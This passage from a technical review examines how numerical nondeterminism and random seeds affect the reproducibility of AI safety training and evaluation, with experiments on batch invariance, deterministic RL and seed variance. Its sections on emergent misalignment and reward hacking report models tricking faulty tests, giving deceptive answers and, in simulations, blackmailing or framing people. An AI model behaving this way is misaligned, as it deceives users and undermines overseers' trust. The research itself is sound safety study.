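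Division causes a similar problem when the software averages gradients. With three digits, a CPU divides 5 by 7 and gets 0.714, while NVIDIA's software multiplies 5 by 0.143, the rounded value of 1/7, and gets 0.715. Hardware also differs in how it handles numbers below about 10⁻³⁸, which single precision can store only with fewer digits. Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default.

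Random number generators can cause much larger differences. Given one seed, the standard generators on CPUs, NVIDIA chips and Apple chips each draw different numbers. On an NVIDIA GPU, the sequence also depends on how the software divides the work among parallel threads. Two runs that report the same seed could therefore differ completely in the starting values of LoRA's A matrix, the units that dropout switches off and the answers sampled from the model.

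### Batch size and the number of devices

A GPU routine, or kernel, that is fast for one request may be slow for a hundred, so the software switches kernels depending on how many requests it processes together. Each kernel adds numbers in a different order, so the result for one request depends on how many others arrive at the same time.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. When Thinking Machines used batch-invariant kernels, which always add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

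The experiment didn't test whether the same happens on prompts where refusing and complying are nearly tied. If it does, a safety benchmark could give slightly different results on a busy server and an idle one, with no change to the model.

The number of GPUs matters for a similar reason. Developers often split a large model's weight matrices among several GPUs, each of which computes part of a sum. Going from two GPUs to four changes how the terms are grouped, even if every GPU uses batch-invariant kernels. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with one, two, four and eight GPUs and three batch sizes, using the same random seeds. On one set of contest problems, the 12 combinations gave 12 different answers to each problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced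 this to an average of 7.87. Zhang and colleagues then made every combination add terms in the same fixed tree, within and across GPUs, and all 12 gave the same answer to each problem.

The arithmetic is quite repeatable when everything stays fixed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical results from runs with the same inputs, GPU model, software versions, number format and number of GPUs sharing the model. In many cases, the batch size also had to match.

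Changing the number of devices during training can also change the data order. Donaghy and colleagues note that ordinary data-loading programs form different batches when the number of workers changes. A developer who moves a run from 8 GPUs to 16 with the same seed may therefore train on data in a different order, which at first causes a far larger difference than rounding does.

### How a last-digit difference grows

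A rounding difference in one gradient slightly changes the weights, so the program computes the next gradient at a slightly different point. Several steps in training can make this difference much larger.

Adam's first step after a reset can amplify rounding differences between runs, because it moves almost every weight by the full learning rate. If rounding makes a weight's gradient slightly positive in one run and slightly negative in the other, the weight moves in opposite directions and ends up two learning rates apart. This holds only if the gradients are large compared with ε.

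Rounding the weights has a similar effect. OPEN-1B's optimizer computes each new weight in FP32 and then rounds it to BF16. Two FP32 values that differ only in the last bit nearly always round to the same BF16 value. But if they lie on either side of a rounding point, they end up one BF16 step apart, which is 0.4 to 0.8% of the weight. FP32 steps are 65,536 times finer than BF16 steps, so if a billion weights all differed between two runs in only the last FP32 bit and were spread evenly between rounding points, about 15,000 would round to different BF16 values.

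Generated text can diverge even more abruptly, since one changed token affects all later ones. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) therefore compares answers from different GPUs only up to the first token that differs.

### Early and late disturbances

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how far small differences spread. They trained two copies of a network deterministically, with the same data order and random draws, and confirmed that undisturbed copies ended up identical. They then slightly changed one copy's weights at a chosen step and trained both to the end.

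Their main measure was the loss barrier. Let θ and θ′ be the final weights of the two copies and ℓ the training loss. The barrier is

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

The loss barrier between two copies of a model is how far the loss rises above a weighted average of the two copies' losses along a straight line between their weights. A barrier near zero suggests that both copies ended in the same low-loss region. A high barrier means they found separate solutions, even if both perform equally well.

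In a small image classifier trained from scratch, disturbing the weights at the start of training by 0.01% of their initial size reliably produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight was enough, even though the change was well below hardware noise. Half a percent of the way through training, the same disturbances had much less effect. Halfway through, only a 10% disturbance produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower rise in the learning rate made the start of training more stable, but even together they didn't remove the effect.

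Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other didn't lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions. The differences also didn't grow exponentially, although a simple theory of chaotic systems would predict that they would. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about the direction of the effect of batch size and weight decay, so we can conclude little about either from the paper.

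Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but longer pretraining didn't always make it more so.

| Model | Fine-tuning task | Effect of the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image network | From CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of image) to CIFAR-10, and the reverse | Barriers of 0.00 to 0.01 from late pretraining checkpoints, for disturbances up to 1%; barriers closer to those of training from scratch from a very early checkpoint |
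| Four vision transformers, 86 to 632 million weights | CIFAR-100 | Larger barriers for earlier and larger disturbances; about ten times larger in the model that had already had an extra round of fine-tuning |
| MultiBERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps | Five language classification tasks | Larger barriers for earlier disturbances; on two of the tasks, the largest barriers came from the longest pretraining |
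| OLMo-1B after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens | Mathematics word problems | Larger barriers for earlier and larger disturbances, and for later pretraining checkpoints |

The longest pretraining gave the largest barriers on two MultiBERT tasks. On one of them, it also gave the best accuracy after fine-tuning, 91% compared with 84% for the shortest pretraining. Kwok and colleagues suggest that a model may overfit its pretraining data and become brittle, but they didn't test this explanation.

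The ResNet-50 results also show that two copies can end up far apart in weight space and still have a low barrier between them. In fine-tuning from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a disturbance of 0.001% near the start left the copies 39.4 apart, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart, so the size of the disturbance hardly mattered. Disturbing the weights a tenth of the way through gave distances of about 38. The barrier was 0.00 in every case, which means the copies stayed in the same low-loss region.

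Of these experiments, the one on OLMo-1B most resembles safety fine-tuning. The model was heavily pretrained, and Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it with AdamW at a peak learning rate of 0.00002, close to the rate in the OLMo 2 recipe. The results suggest that a rounding difference in the first steps of a stage matters more than one near the end. But the fine-tuning results are averages over only two runs, and a barrier measures the loss between two sets of weights, not how many prompts would get a different answer. Liu and colleagues' comparison of OLMo-1B's generated texts, described above, is a better guide to that.

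### Why reinforcement learning is more exposed

In supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO, the training answers are fixed, so rounding affects only how the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it trains on. One changed token can lead to a different answer, reward and update, and that update affects all later answers.

Reinforcement learning has another problem because it usually runs the model in two programs. The sampler, often the open-source program vLLM, generates answers quickly. The trainer computes the gradients. They use the same weights but different kernels, and often different numbers of GPUs, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If π stands for these probabilities, a for an answer and R(a) for its reward, the basic update is

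$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{sampler}}}\Big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{trainer}}(a)\Big]$$

This method's derivation assumes that the two probabilities are equal. When they aren't, the trainer learns from answers that a slightly different model wrote. The mismatch may accumulate over a long answer. If the trainer gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the sampler does, then over 1,000 tokens the probabilities of the whole answer differ by a factor of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. If the errors go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the typical difference is about 3%.

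Developers can correct for the mismatch by multiplying each term by the ratio of the two probabilities, a method called importance weighting. Thinking Machines compared this with removing the mismatch in an 8-billion-weight model trained on mathematics. With neither remedy, the reward collapsed partway through the run. Importance weighting was enough to prevent the collapse, and training went smoothly even though a small mismatch remained. Using identical arithmetic in both programs reduced the mismatch to exactly zero, and training also went smoothly.

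vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a similar experiment with TorchTitan, an open-source training program. The engineers checked every kernel that the two programs used to compute outputs and made them agree to the last bit. They imported vLLM's operations into the trainer and wrote matching backward passes. They then trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. Over 100 steps, the matched run learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward than the unmatched one.

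The matched run was also 2.4 times slower, so it would save time only if it reached a given reward in fewer than 42% of the steps. The demonstration ran on one machine, with the sampler and trainer alternating, which is uncommon in large runs. It also used two copies of the model's code, and a small change to either would break the match.

Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model of the same size on the same problems, with the sampler spread over four GPUs.

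| Arithmetic in sampler and trainer | Final share of problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 |
| Batch-invariant | 0.68 |
| Identical to the last bit | 0.73 |

The improvement at each step suggests that the mismatch harms learning. But each result is a single figure with no spread over seeds, so ordinary variation could explain part of the gap between 0.68 and 0.73. Both this experiment and vLLM's used a small model and a task with checkable answers. Neither measured refusals, so it remains unknown whether the mismatch makes safety training less effective or only less repeatable.

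### What the remedies cost

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two goals that people often confuse, determinism and bitwise reproducibility. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine and software, and bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same result, to the last bit, on different hardware. A run can therefore be deterministic on one GPU and still give a different result on another GPU model.

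Setting a framework's deterministic mode isn't always enough even for the weaker goal, and Zhou and colleagues describe these modes as best-effort. To compare two runs bit by bit, they also turn off automatic tuning and fix both the choice of kernels and the pattern in which GPUs combine their results. When they start from a checkpoint, they restore the rest of the training state along with the weights. They leave timing errors in custom code alone, so that any remaining difference is probably a bug.

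The price rises with the number of things that are allowed to change between runs.

| Remedy | What can change without affecting the result | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of addition in attention's backward pass (Qiang and colleagues) | The timing of the cores | Up to 37.9% lower speed in that pass |
| Batch-invariant sampling (Thinking Machines) | The number of simultaneous requests | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 answers |
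| Batch-invariant sampling with a fixed tree of additions (Zhang and colleagues) | The number of requests and of GPUs | 22 to 63% more time |
| Reproducible arithmetic throughout training (Donaghy and colleagues) | The make and number of chips | About five times slower |

The first figure applies only to the attention step, so it overstates the slowdown of a whole training run. Qiang and colleagues found that much of the slowdown comes from cores waiting for their turn to add. They rearranged the work so that fewer cores wait, which made the deterministic pass up to 1.28 times faster. They also note that making other operations deterministic adds little time in large-batch training.

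Newer software seems to be reducing the performance lost to determinism. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that deterministic mode reduces performance by up to 38% in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, and by up to 25% in its successor. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large open-weight model, describes deterministic and batch-invariant kernels that give matching results in pretraining, post-training and ordinary use, with minimal overhead. *Detent* (2026) makes the choice among existing batch-invariant kernels independent of the batch too, at close to normal speed according to its title. Microsoft's open-source library *RepDL* fixes the rounding and the order of operations for developers who need the same results on different platforms.

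### OPEN-1B

The pretraining of OPEN-1B is the most complete example of a bitwise reproducible run. The company Gensyn trained the model, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs.

Its software adds every sum in one fixed order on all hardware. Each GPU first adds the gradients from its own small batches. The eight GPUs in a machine then combine theirs in ascending order, and the six machines combine their totals in a fixed pattern of pairs. A single computer can do the same additions one after another and get the same bits. Where chips handle arithmetic differently, the software restricts them all to what the most limited one can do. For example, it turns off fused multiply-add everywhere, and it replaces very small numbers with zero because Apple GPUs do.

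It uses a counter-based generator for random numbers. This computes the 50th number directly from the seed and the number 50, so the result is the same whichever chip draws it and however many chips share the work. An ordinary generator updates a hidden state after every draw, so each number depends on how many came before it.

The training data also forms a single numbered stream of text windows, whose order depends only on the seed and the list of files. The software then assigns window m to GPU number m mod R, the remainder after dividing m by the number of GPUs, R. Window 50 would go to GPU 2 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 18 in a cluster of 32, but it would belong to the same training step in both. Engineering problems stopped the run several times. Each restart repeated some steps, and the team checked them by comparing fingerprints of the training state. The same design lets outsiders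 audit individual steps by replaying them.

Donaghy and colleagues measured the cost by running the same model and data in ordinary PyTorch.

| Software, on 48 GPUs | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | none |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a fingerprint at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 times |

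The slowdown of about five times is for 8-bit reproducible arithmetic relative to ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. When both used the 16-bit format, the slowdown was almost nine times. The actual run also recorded a fingerprint at every step, which made it nearly seven times slower than ordinary training would have been. The 8-bit format also worsened the model's loss, which after 400 billion tokens was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version. A more efficient library could reduce much of the slowdown, and the team expects to remove most of the fingerprinting overhead by computing the fingerprints on the GPUs.

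A fivefold slowdown is a serious obstacle in pretraining, but safety fine-tuning is much shorter, so a developer could more easily accept it there. OPEN-1B doesn't demonstrate this, since the release covers only pretraining. A reproducible safety run with reinforcement learning would also need reproducible sampling and scoring of answers.

### Deterministic reinforcement learning in practice

*Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, documents what it takes to make runs reproducible in verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library. Verl's full deterministic mode is meant to produce identical results when the same configuration is run twice, but not across different hardware.

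The mode fixes the random seeds and uses deterministic kernels in the trainer and batch-invariant kernels in the sampler. Requests normally reach the sampler in an order that depends on timing, so the mode gives each one a fixed priority. It also fixes how Python orders certain collections, because that order can affect which server handles a request.

Total speed typically falls by 10 to 30% in runs that don't use a reward model, a second model that scores the answers. The slowdown can be much greater in runs that do, because the software has to score the answers one at a time. Safety training often needs a reward model to judge whether a reply is harmful, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer against the correct one.

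Runs can still differ even with everything turned on. Some GPU operations have no deterministic version, and the software runs them anyway after giving a warning. The mode also doesn't work for agents that use tools over several turns. A web search or a program may take a different amount of time in each run, so requests can't be made to return to the sampler in the same order. Training a model to refuse harmful tasks while it uses tools is therefore among the hardest kinds of safety training to repeat exactly. Hu and colleagues recommend the mode for debugging, testing and research, and advise developers to leave it off in production.

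### One repeatable outcome

Fixing all the randomness makes one outcome repeatable but doesn't show how typical that outcome is. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B with a single seed, 42. Anyone can verify its training steps bit for bit, but nobody knows how different the model would have been with another seed.

The same applies to a safety result. If a developer repeats a deterministic fine-tuning run ten times, all ten models will refuse the same prompts, so the standard deviation will be zero whether the recipe works with almost every seed or only with this one. Repeating the seed on ordinary, nondeterministic hardware gives some spread, but probably too little. Kwok and colleagues found that two runs diverged no more after a single small disturbance than when they were given different random draws from that point onward.

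Exact repeatability can even make a lucky result seem more reliable. Suppose that refusal rates across seeds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A developer who trains with 20 seeds and releases the model with the highest refusal rate can expect that rate to be about 5.6 points above the recipe's average. Others could reproduce that model exactly and still get a worse one when they use the recipe with a new seed. The developer has to vary the seed and report all the results to show what the recipe usually produces.

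## How much do safety results vary from seed to seed?

Researchers usually run a safety fine-tuning experiment only once because repeating it is expensive. Studies that vary the seed, mostly with two to five runs, suggest that large safety effects tend to appear with any seed, though their size can shift by several percentage points. Small differences between methods can vanish or reverse when the seed changes.

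### Harmless fine-tuning with five seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained LoRA adapters for five passes through the data and repeated each run with five seeds. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. A judge model, a copy of Mistral-7B trained on human labels, classified whether each answer fulfilled the request. The harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled.

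Fraser and colleagues measured repeatability without changing the seed. They ran the benchmark five times on each model at temperature 0.7, a setting at which the model picks its tokens partly at random. The five scores differed, generally by more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. Each model's weights were the same in all five runs, so this spread came from measurement.

A separate experiment compared five models given the same training with different seeds. Harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations of model and data. At temperature zero, the differences between the five scores came from the seed, while at 0.7 they came from both the seed and the random choice of tokens. The largest gap was for Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. The discussion of data order mentions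 a larger difference between seeds, of 26 points.

GPT-4o-mini became less harmful when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, probably because OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning. The increase in harmfulness therefore applies to open models that a user fine-tunes without such measures.

In the same study, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher using only one seed could have found the opposite. Replacing the original answers in the training data with Llama's own answers to the same questions lowered harmfulness so much that variation between seeds could not obscure the difference.

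### Noise in the measurement

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied measurement noise without training any models. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, at four temperatures with five sampling seeds each. These seeds affect only how a trained model picks its tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

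Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. This share, averaged over the four models, fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

These rates can make a model seem more erratic than it is. A model that complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses has a 64% chance of giving both kinds of answer in 20 attempts. The instability was also concentrated in certain topics. For 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, but this was true of none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models answer inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

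Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12% of requests received more than one label. The rounding differences described above are probably one reason. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for only 17.6% of requests, while Llama 3.1 did so for 73.4%.

The judge also added noise. Qwen 2.5 produced identical texts for 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels to 9 of them. These 9 are among the 81 requests whose labels changed for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the model's other answers, it would account for about 50 of the 81. This is a rough guess, because requests with identical answers may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature, which probably added to the inconsistency.

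### Repeated answers and repeated runs

A simple formula separates the two kinds of noise. Suppose a researcher trains R models with different seeds, gives each the same n prompts and collects k answers per prompt. Let σ²_run be the variance between the models' true scores, meaning the scores they would get with unlimited answers. Let σ²_ans be the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts, where p is the probability that an answer counts as harmful. If the runs and answers are independent, the variance of the overall average ȳ is

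$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{ans}}}{R\,n\,k}$$

Repeated answers reduce only the second term, while repeated training runs reduce both. Random errors by the judge add to the second term if the judge labels each answer independently. The table uses 440 prompts, a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs and σ²_ans = 0.1.

| Training runs | Answers per prompt | Standard error of the average |
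|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 10 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 10 | 1.4 points |

With these numbers, collecting ten times as many answers from one model barely reduces the error, which can't fall below 3 points. Training five models cuts the error by more than half. For a developer testing a single checkpoint for release, the first term drops out, and collecting more answers is the right way to reduce the error.

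The formula also helps interpret the gap between 0.73 and 0.82. At an average score of about 0.775, σ²_ans can be at most 0.775 × 0.225 ≈ 0.174, so randomness in the answers adds a standard error of at most 0.02 to each model's score. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.3 standard deviations on average, so if the seed had no effect, the five scores would typically span less than 0.05. A span of 0.09 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.039. Subtracting the largest possible variance from the answers leaves a standard deviation of about 0.033 for the seed. This was the widest gap in the study, so the typical effect of the seed was smaller.

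Two other errors don't shrink with more runs or more answers. The prompts are a sample of all the harmful requests people might make, and another sample would give a different score. A judge can be consistently too strict or too lenient, which shifts the results of every run.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training on bad examples. Betley and colleagues first observed it after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

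Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, looked for it in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, and collected over a million responses. For each of two seeds, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. They measured the effect as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two copies' true averages were equal.

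| Model | Effect with seed 100 | Effect with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

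Schreiber and Goldstein call the misalignment effect consistent if it is significant with both seeds. Only two of the twelve models met that standard. Three showed significant misalignment with only one seed, and six, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, showed it with neither. The remaining model had no result for the second seed.

However, a significant result with one seed and an insignificant one with another doesn't show that the seeds had different effects. Each effect's standard error can be calculated from its p-value. If both seeds' results are about equally noisy, the gap between seeds is only about 1.5 standard errors for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and 1.8 for Qwen3-30B-Base. Measurement noise alone could plausibly produce gaps of that size. Of these four models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected, shows the clearest sign of a seed effect. Its two results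 have opposite signs and differ by 2.8 standard errors, but a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in 20 studies that compared 11 models.

The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, because models often learn the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 with both seeds. A stopping point chosen from one run may therefore be too late for another, so developers would need to test checkpoints in each run.

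Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, but they caution that the largest few may account for it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size in eight open models trained on 13 datasets. It used one seed for each of the 104 combinations, so its error estimates reflect uncertainty from the evaluation data but not from the choice of seed. The role of size remains unsettled, and the disagreement may have nothing to do with seeds, since the two studies used different models and data.

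Some evidence suggests that the same internal changes recur across seeds. In an informal check, researchers fine-tuned one Llama and one Qwen model on bad medical advice with three seeds each, and listed the 200 internal features (patterns of activation that tend to have a recognisable meaning) that changed most in each run. For Llama, 145 features appeared on all three lists, and for Qwen, 158 did. Of ten features that an earlier run had linked to misalignment, all ten were on every Llama list, but only five were on every Qwen list. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong runs that stayed better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Both results suggest that these runs tend toward similar solutions, though neither covers many models or tasks.

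### Safety training with several seeds

The results so far concern training that damages safety. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) repeated safety training itself. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests that a second model had disguised, and compared their method, also called DACE, with an earlier one, MAGIC. Each method had three seeds, and the published MAGIC run counted as one of MAGIC's three. The table gives averages and standard deviations across seeds. The last column divides the gap between the methods by their pooled standard deviation.

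| Measure | MAGIC | DACE | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 19.7 ± 1.6% | 6.9 ± 0.7% | 10.7 |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests (HarmBench) | 5.4 ± 0.7% | 2.5 ± 0.1% | 5.5 |
| Harmful requests refused (XSTest) | 85.5 ± 1.3% | 88.3 ± 0.8% | 2.6 |
| Harmful requests refused (OR-Bench) | 97.5 ± 1.5% | 98.9 ± 0.4% | 1.3 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 94.2 ± 0.5% | 94.1 ± 0.2% | 0.1 |

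With three runs of each method, a gap must be at least about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. The first two gaps are far above that. The third is only slightly above it, which is weak evidence in a study with 11 safety measures. The last two are too small to rank the methods, and Yu and colleagues attribute the difference on harmless XSTest requests to the seed. But on harmless requests from WildJailbreak, DACE answered 99.4% on average and MAGIC answered 97.2%, and every DACE run scored higher than every MAGIC run.

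Changing the judge changed the results much more than changing the seed. The original judge, Qwen3Guard, had provided both the training reward and the test labels, so the trained models may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. Yu and colleagues re-scored a DACE model with two independent judges, WildGuard and GPT-4o, and compared it with MAGIC's published scores from the same judges. On WildJailbreak, DACE's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% with Qwen3Guard to 25.7% with either new judge. MAGIC's rate was 46.7% with WildGuard and 26.2% with GPT-4o.

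DACE stayed ahead of MAGIC on nearly all measures of harmful answers, but with GPT-4o as the judge, the WildJailbreak gap shrank from 13 points to half a point, less than the standard deviation between seeds with the original judge. A result can thus hold across every seed and still depend heavily on how it is measured.

Refusals of harmless requests varied more in another study. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to control which topics it refuses, using two seeds for each of three recipes. Across the checkpoints compared, seeds differed by at most 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, but by up to 8 points in the rate of mistaken refusals on XSTest. These are the largest differences over many checkpoints, so a typical difference would be smaller. Even so, one run isn't enough to show that a recipe reduces mistaken refusals by a few points.

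For preference optimization, *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) measured helpfulness rather than safety. It trained a Mistral 7B model with two methods, using three seeds for each. Win rates against a reference model had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.5 points for one method and 1.4 for the other, well below the 4.4-point gap between the methods.

### Reward hacking and other reinforcement learning

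In reinforcement learning, the seed can affect whether a behaviour appears at all. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems with faulty tests. The model could earn rewards by tricking the tests instead of solving the problems, a behaviour called reward hacking. Some runs never learned to do this, and their misalignment didn't rise. The runs that did learn became more misaligned in other situations. An average over only the runs that learned to hack therefore measures something different from an average over all runs.

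Jose and Stastny tested whether they could prevent this wider misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The training made the misalignment worse. They scored misalignment by averaging ten measures, including simulated situations where the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored 0.25 to 0.36.

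The two ranges don't overlap. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only the actual division produces a difference this large, which gives a p-value of 1/126, or about 0.008. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is much less certain. Comparing one run from each group could have shown a difference anywhere from 0.01 to 0.30.

Jose and Stastny also explain that their main error bars may be too narrow because they pooled test results across runs, treating each test result, rather than each training run, as an independent observation. They therefore repeated the analysis with one score per run, in line with the formula above.

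*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a precise measurement of one run can be misleading. It used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, and measured how strongly the model's behaviour depended on the reasoning it wrote. The three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithfulness reward. Each run's result was statistically significant against its own controls, but the accuracy reward's effect changed sign between seeds. The study did not measure refusals, but measurements of safety could vary in the same way.

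Published recipes don't necessarily show how much safety results vary from seed to seed. A recipe that lists one seed per stage, as the OLMo 2 recipe does, lets others repeat the run, but readers can't tell from it whether the developer tried other seeds and picked the best result. Varying only the fine-tuning seed also misses differences between pretraining runs, which Chang and colleagues examine.

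### Which findings survive a change of seed?

The fewer runs each method has, the larger the gap between methods must be to count as evidence. If results are normally distributed with similar spreads, a gap is significant at the 5% level when it is at least about 4.3 standard deviations with two runs per method, 2.3 with three, 1.5 with five and 0.9 with ten. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a difference of about 4.4 points would therefore be significant, but one of 2 points would not. Reliably detecting a gap of a given size takes more runs than these figures suggest, as the seed-budget formula above shows.

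| Finding | Seeds or runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning makes two small open models more harmful | 5 in each of 4 settings | Survives, but the size varies |
| Training on insecure code misaligns DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B | 2 per model | Survives in both seeds |
| The same training misaligns three other open models | 2 per model | Uncertain |
| DACE resists disguised requests better than MAGIC | 3 per method | Survives with the original judge; too close to call on WildJailbreak with GPT-4o |
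| DACE and MAGIC differ in how often they answer harmless XSTest requests | 3 per method | Too close to call |
| Documents approving of reward hacking increase later misalignment | 4 with, 5 without | Survives, but the size is uncertain |
| A faithfulness reward makes behaviour depend more on written reasoning than an accuracy reward does | 3 per reward | Too close to call |

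## How much is settled by the pretraining run?

The studies in the previous section changed the seed only after pretraining. Researchers rarely repeat pretraining itself because it takes far more compute than fine-tuning. *PolyPythias* (2025) repeated it for small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. The results were largely stable, with some exceptions, but the models weren't trained to refuse harmful requests.

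Chang and colleagues repeated both pretraining and safety training to test whether two models with the same pretraining data and safety training fail on the same jailbreak prompts. A new pretraining run changed the pattern of failures far more than a new fine-tuning seed did, and almost as much as different pretraining data did.

### The 150 models

The base models (pretrained but not yet fine-tuned) came from *DataDecide* (2025), a collection built for comparing pretraining data. It covers 25 data recipes, each with its own sources, filtering and mixing. For each recipe, Chang and colleagues took three models with about a billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens with a different seed, which set both the initial weights and the data order.

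They then gave each of the 75 base models the same fine-tuning as OLMo 2 1B, except for its reinforcement learning stages. About 13% of the supervised examples concerned safety. They ran this fine-tuning with two seeds per base model, which produced 150 models. The seed changed only the order of the examples.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and the classifier WildGuard labelled every coherent answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates for each prompt. Chang and colleagues compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 when two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

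Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would have a measured correlation below 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into two halves and correlated the profiles from the two halves. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full set of 20 answers is

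$$\rho=\frac{2h}{1+h}$$

For models a and b with a measured correlation of r, the corrected correlation is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

For example, two fine-tuned copies of one base model had a typical measured correlation of 0.930. Correcting for reliabilities of about 0.945 gives 0.930/0.945, or 0.984. The correction removes noise caused by sampling answers but not the judge's errors.

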